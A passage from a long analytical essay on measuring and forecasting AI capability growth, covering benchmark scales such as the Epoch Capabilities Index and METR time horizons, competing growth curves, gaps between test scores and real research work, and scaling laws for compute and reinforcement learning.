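Both descriptions are claims about the size of gains. In exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage every month, while "hitting a wall" means reaching a plateau. Checking either claim requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. The Celsius scale has this property, since going from 10 to 20°C is as much warming as going from 20 to 30°C. Saying that something has doubled also requires a true zero, which the Celsius scale lacks, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

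### Test scores and chess-style ratings

Nguyen and Fithian cite an August 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Lewis argues that the available measures rank AI models in roughly the right order but can't establish how far apart the models are.

Raw test scores can rank ability without measuring how large the differences are. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but not 50% better. A score of zero seldom means complete inability, and the last few points on a benchmark may take much more or much less skill than the first few.

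Chess players use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. This works because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning. Testers can rate AI models in a similar way by comparing their results. But most work isn't a contest, so a model that outscores another on 99.9% of coding tests isn't a thousand times better at coding.

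### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models released many years apart. Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. Models that have taken several of the same tests link the tests together, much as pupils who sit two exams show which one is harder. The index rests on one equation:

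score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the one in METR's formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits C, D and α to all the scores together. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

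In Epoch AI's worked example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

The assumed curve also determines how much each gain counts. On ARC-AGI, rising from 50% to 60% is worth 1.9 ECI points, and rising from 85% to 95% is worth 5.8. The second gain counts about three times as much because of the choice of σ, not because of anything in the scores themselves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, describes a simpler assumption, in which scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability until they reach 100%. The two gains would then count the same.

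Lewis accepts that a different curve would not change the broad picture much, since the ECI correlates at 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. The tests are a bigger worry. Benchmark developers aim for tasks that current models can almost do, and the benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of them also test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which newer models are trained to do well. This could explain some of the speed-up that both the ECI and METR's time horizons show in 2024. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it seems.

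### Time horizons and human time

Time horizons look like a better candidate because they have a true zero and real multiples. But Lewis finds that on METR's tasks, a model's horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points it adds to its raw score, so the same passes and failures produce a fairly straight line on a chart of scores and a steep upward curve on a chart of horizons. Lewis suggests that this is due to people rather than AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Treating horizons as a measure of ability also has odd results. Claude Opus 4.6 gained about seven hours on Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five, so by that measure one version update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

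*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* gives a simple model of task difficulty in which the same test results show exponential growth on one scale and linear growth on another. It assumes that a task is only as hard as its hardest step and that the difficulty of each step is a random number. A task with t steps is then as hard as the largest of t random numbers. An AI's skill is treated as the largest of h such numbers. The AI succeeds if the largest of all h + t numbers is one of its own, which has a probability of h/(h + t). This is METR's logistic formula with β at about 0.69, and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling h doubles the odds of success on any given task, which is worth about 120 Elo points. If the horizon of a series of AIs doubles every four months, it therefore grows exponentially, while their Elo rating rises linearly by about 120 points every four months.

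The best reply is that a scale can be useful without measuring ability itself. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) presents the horizon as a way to convert benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people. Someone predicting when AI will complete month-long software projects needs to know how long the projects take people, but doesn't need a theory of intelligence. Employers also pay for work by the hour. Cotra considers human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

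This reply holds only if human time predicts what AI finds hard, as it does for METR's tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results alone, then compared the estimates with human times. The logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in estimated difficulty. The link is weaker elsewhere. According to METR, OpenAI found that the price of freelance software tasks, which should roughly track the hours they take, didn't correlate with a model's success rate. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fitted horizons to a set of maths and programming problems, treats them as summaries of one benchmark rather than fixed properties of a model. The reply therefore justifies saying that AI can do software tasks twice as long as before, but not that it is twice as capable.

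### How difficulty rises with task length

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, the same for every model, that could rise steeply in some places and level off in others.

In a fuller version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, because two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are. They accounted for the tendency of a model's repeated runs on the same task to have the same result. The runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

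Both versions predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's straight line did, on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the fitted curve is nearly flat. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder, so a slightly better model can have a horizon several times as long. A rise from 4 minutes to 15 on METR's chart may therefore reflect very little progress. Below 2 minutes and above 30, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time humans take.

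The analysis also gives each model an ability score based on its results on every task. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic axis. METR's straight line seems to have averaged out the flat stretch, which makes its chart a better record of ability on these tasks than of literal task length. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend, but their ability scores don't settle Lewis's objection, because the scores are still measured in odds of passing METR's tasks.

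The same problem could return with longer tasks. The analysed tasks take up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, horizons will rise sharply while models improve at their usual rate. If they are much harder, steady improvement will look like a plateau.

### Three curves from one starting point

Even on an agreed scale, very different futures can share the same early data. Suppose a model's horizon is one hour and is doubling every four months. If the doubling time never changes, the horizon after t months is:

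h = 2^(t/4)

An S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours starts at almost exactly the same rate:

h = 1000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t/4))

On a third curve, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before.

| Months | Each doubling 8% quicker | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 230 | 64 | 60 |
| 32 | 4,900 | 256 | 204 |
| 40 | 650,000 | 1,024 | 506 |

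After two years, the exponential is only 6% above a curve that will soon level off. Real measurements are far less precise than that. METR's error ranges have typically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Its original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Choices in the analysis can also matter more than the 6% gap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Leaving out the public tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours. The better record lowered the estimate because the model's few failures on easy tasks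 had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks.

Suppose a tester measures 64 hours at month 24, with a twofold error range of 32 to 128 hours. The exponential and the S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours both fit this result. An S-curve with a ceiling of 63 hours also fits, because it would have reached 32 hours by then, the bottom of the range. METR gives this as a reason not to fit S-curves to its data, since small changes in the early part of the curve can produce very different ceilings. The same uncertainty weakens any argument that uses the exponential to rule out a ceiling.

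Narrowing a twofold range to 6% would take about 130 times as many tasks, or roughly 29,000, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. Waiting would be easier, because by month 40 the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve.

### The case for an S-curve

No real process grows exponentially forever, so the question is when growth will slow. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that it might already have begun to slow. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, and its inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, was 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

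That comparison favours the S-curve, as they acknowledge, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizons themselves, so the few latest models have nearly all the influence on the fit and the models before 2023 have almost none.

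In their second and more interesting argument, they treated a model's horizon as the product of two contributions, one from basic training and one from training in step-by-step reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They proved that the product of several S-curves with staggered starts can look exponential until the last one flattens. They estimated that basic training passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning training would do so in June 2026. Growth would then end unless developers found something new to scale.

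Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, uses the aircraft speed record as a precedent. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each improved and reached a limit, and the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. The post also lists forecasts that trends would flatten sooner than they did, including official projections that predicted a slowdown in solar power year after year.

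The simple S-curve has failed. It put the inflection point in June 2025, when horizons were about two hours. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so the implied ceiling was roughly four hours. Opus 4.6 passed that, as even the lower end of its range was 5.3 hours. The two-part model gave almost the same projections as METR's older exponential until July 2026. At that exponential's doubling time of 196 days, GPT-5's 138-minute horizon would have grown to about seven hours by July 2026. Within a few months of that July, models were completing week-long tasks, so both projections were much too low.

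This doesn't refute the idea of stacked S-curves, because developers may have found further things to scale. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), a version for the machine-learning conference ICML, still claims that the inflection point has passed. The later results make that hard to defend, but the weaker claim that continued growth depends on further breakthroughs is still reasonable.

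Astral Codex Ten suggests that someone with no theory of what drives the trend should assume it will last about as long again as it already has. If the trend began in 2019, that gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of a change within two. But if it began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, a change within two years is slightly more likely than not. A better estimate has to come from the causes of growth, such as the supply of chips and money.

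### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project thinks horizons may grow faster than exponentially even without AI speeding up research. One argument, set out in *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, is that lengthening a task adds less difficulty the longer the task already is. Going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks may require new skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. An AI that can complete week-long tasks may already have most of the skills it needs for ten-week tasks.

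The other argument is that an AI at least as good as people at everything would have an infinite horizon, because it could do any task that people can, however long. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is going to exist, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. On the third curve in the table, the doublings take 4, 3.68, 3.39 months and so on, which add up to 4/(1 − 0.92), or 50 months, when the horizon becomes infinite.

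Forecasts depend heavily on this assumption. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter, d, for how hard each doubling is compared with the last, and values below 1 give faster-than-exponential growth. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that raising d from 0.92 to 1 moved the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR found that plausible settings could put the first Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

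The argument from infinity is largely circular. The present trend may never produce an AI that matches people at everything. Random mistakes are a further obstacle. METR's three-second tasks include picking out a shell script from four file names, while one eight-hour task asks for a 30-fold speed-up of a trading program. The longer task is harder to understand and has many more steps at which a capable model might make a mistake. As long as each step carries some risk of a fatal mistake, the horizon stays finite, as in Ord's model.

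The argument about skills is stronger, but it applies to real work. People who do well in a week-long work trial usually do well in the job, whereas AI models already pass many such trials for jobs they can't do. METR's tasks resemble the trials more than the jobs, so a week-long horizon on those tasks may not mean an AI has the skills a year-long project needs.

The measurements offer little support for a faster-than-exponential curve either. Hilton thinks it unreasonable to give such a fit to METR's data more than about 5% weight. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the case for the curve is mainly conceptual, and that existing data hardly distinguish it from an exponential.

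### Evidence that could separate the curves

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted an exponential, two curves that could rise faster, and an S-curve to METR's revised data. The four curves fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The exponential reached a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 on average, and one of the faster curves did so in December 2029. The S-curve almost never reached even one month. A METR researcher replied that the earlier data, back to 2019, would favour the exponential or something slightly faster. Moss added those data and still found little difference in fit.

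Successive doubling times would be more informative than the latest horizon. A horizon of 230 hours at month 24 could come from the accelerating curve or from a plain exponential that doubles every three months. But on the accelerating curve, the doubling time would fall from four months to about two by month 24, and to less than one by month 40. On the S-curve, it would still be 4.3 months at month 24, then about eight at month 40. METR's most recent doubling time, about 110 days, is within the error range of its January estimate, so it doesn't clearly show that growth is speeding up or slowing down. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that the error ranges are too wide to show changes over short periods, although the trend over several years is clear.

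Testers would also need to time people on tasks that take a week or more, and have enough models attempt those tasks to show how difficulty rises at those lengths. Otherwise they couldn't tell a change in AI progress from a change in the tasks.

The pattern of failures could also help. If a model fails a month-long task in some runs and passes it in others, slips are probably the main problem, and making them rarer should lengthen horizons without a sudden jump. If it fails in every run, it probably lacks a skill the task requires. Faster-than-exponential growth would become more likely if models that acquired such a skill on month-long tasks soon passed year-long ones too.

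## Checking whether test scores carry over to real work

A forecast of general intelligence also depends on whether an agent that can do a 40-hour test task can do a week of somebody's job. In November 2026 OpenAI published some of the most direct evidence so far, the success rates of agents on tasks its own researchers give them. The rates are rising quickly but are far lower than benchmark results suggest.

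### How test tasks differ from jobs

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of five ways in which its original tasks differed from real work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. The agent's surroundings stay much the same unless it changes them.

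Suppose a shop asks a programmer to make its online checkout faster, but nobody has decided how fast it needs to be. The programmer may have to ask a colleague why the code does something odd, get another to approve a change, and keep the site running through a sale. A benchmark version of this task would supply the code, a target time and some tests, but leave out most of the work with colleagues and the live site.

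METR rated its tasks on 16 such factors, which it called "messiness". No model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. But those models dated from early 2025 or earlier. METR also found that success had been rising at a similar rate on both halves, which suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it.

Familiarity with the project makes a bigger difference. METR found that its own engineers, who knew its code, resolved some issues in it 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors whose times it uses for comparison. If the same ratio applies to long tasks, a job that takes a contractor 40 hours would take an insider between 2.2 and 8 hours. Employers usually compare an agent with an insider.

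Witkin also objects that METR paid its contractors by the hour, which gave them a reason to take their time, although METR also offered bonuses for speed. Of the 35 task families that Witkin could identify, 21 used public tasks or had public solutions, so models may have seen some of them in training. Witkin concludes that the chart conveys almost nothing of substance. That goes too far, because an unrealistic test can still predict real performance. Comparing the two shows whether it does.

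### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The November figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and count the tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have needed, since nobody timed a person on these tasks. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI said an AI agent classified each task as a success or failure by looking for evidence of how it had turned out. The September analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed many judgement tasks, since their results are the hardest to confirm. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison.

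The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a tenth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were this kind of code, agents would succeed at about 30% of them. Raising the share of monitoring to half would raise the average to 52%, even if the agents had not improved at either kind of work.

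OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and the September report shows that they did. Monitoring was among the uses that grew notably between January and August. People also learn which tasks an agent tends to get wrong and stop assigning them. Both changes would raise the success rate.

Greater trust has the opposite effect, because people hand over harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If tasks of a given length also became harder, the figures understate how much the agents improved. The doubling from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that agents are completing more of the work researchers give them, but a poor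 measure of how much the agents have improved.

The 46% is probably too high for research work as a whole, because researchers don't give an agent tasks they expect it to fail. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

People can get a lot from an agent that often fails when left alone. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, which helps explain how it can do this despite a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. According to the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of that length in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also describes a survey of 101 people at the company, in which the median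 respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of output.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these internal records with predictions based on benchmarks, which convert a model's ECI score into a METR-style horizon at 80% success. For the same models, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, with ratios of 111 and 114.

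Naam's other figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The best models' 80% horizon, as estimated from benchmarks, was 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one.

The OpenAI figure is plausible. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two October success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This fit treats every task in a band as having the band's geometric mean length (2.8 or 5.7 hours). The 80% horizon is much less certain because it requires extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table.

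Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. Testers need tasks that a machine can mark, so they choose work that is more clear-cut than what people do in their jobs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI also found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The dispute is over the gap's size and cause, and Naam lists three objections.

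**The ECI may be the wrong starting point,** but the gap remains without it. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the slope assumed earlier puts its 80% horizon at about eight hours, 40 times the internal figure of 12 minutes. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours at 50%, gives about 2.3 hours at 80%, still 11 times the internal figure. The conversion could be off by a factor of three without changing Naam's main point.

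**Even if Anthropic is far ahead, its lead wouldn't explain the 33-fold gap.** That figure compares OpenAI's models at work with the same models on tests. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published an equivalent record. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's own measure, in which the share of research and development led by Claude grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the percentage can't be converted into an unaided horizon. A 33-fold lead would be about five doublings, or 22 months of progress at 131 days each, and the two companies' public models are much closer than that on shared benchmarks.

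**Some tasks may be impossible.** A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or forget to give it access to a file. Benchmark developers try to remove such tasks, but nobody removes them from a working day. They shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% one, as refitting the October curve to only the possible tasks shows:

| Share of tasks nobody could complete | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
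|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

If 30% of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is nearly five times as long, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to about sevenfold. The true share of impossible tasks is unknown. It can't exceed 21% for monitoring, where agents succeeded 79% of the time, but it could be higher for other work. Giving people a sample of the same tasks would provide an estimate, since they presumably don't finish all of them either.

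Familiarity with the code could account for much of the remaining gap. METR's times come from people new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for staff who know its systems, an hour in those estimates covers more work than an hour in METR's times. Dividing 33 by METR's factor of 5 to 18 leaves a gap of only about two- to sevenfold, even before allowing for impossible tasks.

Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon isn't the length of job an agent can do unaided. The evidence that models are 33 times less capable than their scores suggest is much weaker, because the comparison doesn't separate lower ability from the effects of bad instructions and of measuring human hours differently.

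### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update included tasks that no program could mark. In one of them, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", whereas METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar", so a design could evidently reach the bar without being useful.

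Models can't easily learn to design tests through reinforcement learning. A design may look sensible, and only months later do people discover that it is useless because models have found a shortcut or the results don't distinguish between them. Training would have to wait months for a reward signal or rely on experts to guess how well the test would work.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy has no answer key, so this comparison has to use somebody's opinion as the standard, which makes it less conclusive than a failed software test. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends for this kind of work to remain difficult to establish, and without a trend nobody can estimate when models will catch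 up.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) shows that the same generation of agents could recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code, work that would take a person weeks. They were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or predicting what an opponent would do. Designing a useful test requires judgement but takes an expert far less time than rewriting a large program, so the time a task takes is a poor guide to how much judgement it needs.

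OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness in interviews for the November report. They criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", careless output in large quantities. They credited people with all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex had helped to produce important insights about pretraining for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas. These are impressions, but they come from people who dealt with the agents daily and had some reason to hope that their own judgement was still needed.

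### Whether developers get more done

Another check is to give people the model and measure their work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. For this reason, surveys of how much people think AI helps them, including OpenAI's, deserve some caution.

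At the time, the same models were scoring impressively on coding benchmarks. But the developers already knew their projects and had high standards for the code. They also spent time writing instructions and correcting the models' output, and few benchmarks count that time.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models. In the raw results, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both error ranges included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the true speed-up was probably larger because some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, to avoid doing that work without AI. Suppose AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and make no difference to the others. The average saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds the five tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving is zero.

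Running several agents at once causes a second problem. A developer who used to finish one task every 40 minutes might now finish three together in an hour. Each task takes longer from start to finish, but the developer gets twice as much done. METR judged the old design unreliable and began looking for others.

One replacement avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, so a better model can quickly make a large difference to people's work. But the running time of a script is easy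 to measure, and the result may not apply to messier research.

### Code that passes tests but isn't good enough

Writing code faster doesn't make a developer more productive if colleagues reject the code. For a March 2026 note, METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 changes that AI had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. That estimate is adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, since they also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some of the AI changes broke other code, and others were badly written.

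The result shows that when agents score 80% on a benchmark, the share of their work that a project would use unchanged could be much lower. It doesn't rule out that today's agents could produce acceptable code, because the agents tested dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments.

Counting the changes a project accepts would be a stricter test than running automatic checks, but it also has weaknesses. Developers told to double their pull requests (proposed code changes) could meet the target partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces. A useless feature that breaks nothing may also stay in a product for years.

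Even good code is only part of a finished product, so a team could write much more code without releasing much more software. New programs may also have few users if developers produce more than people want.

### Which gaps are closing

Agents are catching up fastest on well-defined work. Fitting the same curve to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, only slightly slower than METR's rate of one every 131 days. The October horizon on OpenAI's internal work is about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour test horizon, a lag of roughly a year and a half at METR's rate. If these rates continue, agents will reach the week-long jobs too, though somewhat later than the tests suggest.

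The same calculation gives a less encouraging result for reliability, with the 80% horizon rising only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam likewise found that it grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. Impossible tasks and changes in delegation could explain part of this slow growth. But if it's real, companies will be able to delegate longer tasks but will still have to check nearly all of the results, and the gap between test scores and performance on real work will widen.

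The gap in judgement could also last while scores rise, because developers can keep raising scores by training on checkable tasks. METR's ratings for test design have gone from "clearly below" to "borderline above", so there's no sign of a fixed limit, but one step isn't enough to calculate a rate of improvement.

Better coding alone won't close the gap between code and finished products. Suppose coding takes 40% of the work behind a release and people do the rest at their old speed. Making coding three times as fast would raise releases by about 36%. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only about 67% until AI also sped up other tasks, such as reviewing changes and finding out what customers need.

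## Checking how long the inputs can keep growing

Agents will reach week-long jobs on schedule only if developers can keep supplying whatever has driven the trend so far, whether that is more compute, more data, better algorithms (methods that get more out of the same compute) or more work by researchers. Since 2020 the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and few things in an economy can grow that fast for long.

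### How much each input contributes

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats a model's time horizon as a function of "effective compute", which is training compute times a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the compute, the multiplier doubles. Researchers' labour increases effective compute mainly by raising this multiplier.

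They estimated the effect of compute alone by comparing large and small models from the same family, which share training methods. Across Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454, so ten times as much compute made it about 2.8 times as long. METR's horizons had grown faster than this relationship could explain, and algorithms would have had to become about 3.5 times as efficient each year to account for the difference.

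Compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, so effective compute grows 17.5-fold. Raising 17.5 to the power 0.454 gives 3.7, a little above the 3.3-fold yearly growth in METR's original seven-month doubling trend. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied roughly 56% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms 44%. This split is uncertain because the 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so compute's share could be anywhere from 31% to 71%.

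### The cost of halving the error

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute. They advised spending most of any extra compute on a bigger network. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that network size and data should grow together, and fitted this scaling law:

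error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants A and B set the size of the other two terms, which together make up the reducible error. The exponents a and b set how quickly those terms shrink, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated them at 0.34 and 0.28.

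Halving the first term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving the second takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as much data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so halving the reducible error takes about 91 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes 2.8 years, and the next halving would take another 91-fold increase. The result is sensitive to the exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-analysed the 2022 data and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which would reduce the compute increase to roughly 50-fold.

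More parameters can't make up for a lack of data. With the 2022 constants, the parameter term is 0.046 and the data term is 0.084 for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would eliminate only the parameter term, which is about a third of the 0.130 total.

Developers no longer follow the 2022 recipe closely. It implied about 20 training tokens per parameter, but Meta gave its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model nearly 1,900, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run for millions of users than a larger one. The formula also covers only text prediction, so it leaves out gains from post-training.

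### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, developers could also use compute for much more reinforcement learning and for longer chains of reasoning in each answer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows the best ECI score rising by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

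Toby Ord thinks much of this boost was temporary. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On problems from the AIME, an American maths contest, using 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

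Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value at first because developers were doing so little of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and its successor o3 raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached equal spending by July 2025.

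From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute. Ord's comparisons suggest that it grew about 100-fold between o1 and GPT-5, released 11 months later. Growth of fivefold a year is about a third of that pace on a logarithmic scale. The gains already made would remain, though. If horizons doubled every 131 days for two years instead of every seven months, they would be more than four times as long as on the slower trend, and would stay so even if growth then returned to the slower rate.

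Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its original charts, and Ord read the slopes off a few points. Better algorithms can also make the slopes steeper. In one academic comparison, a newer training method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one, although the comparison was done at a much smaller scale than o1.

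Epoch AI also disputes that long answers will stay expensive. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at five- to tenfold a year, but warns that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

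In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump from cheap reinforcement learning. The version dated a month later allowed for "another jump or two". If the cheap gains had run out then, progress should have slowed during 2026. Instead, the doubling time for METR's horizons went from an estimated 131 days, or 4.3 months, in January to about 3.6 months in November. Better training methods are the most likely explanation, though longer and more expensive answers could account for some of the growth.

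### How fast each input is growing

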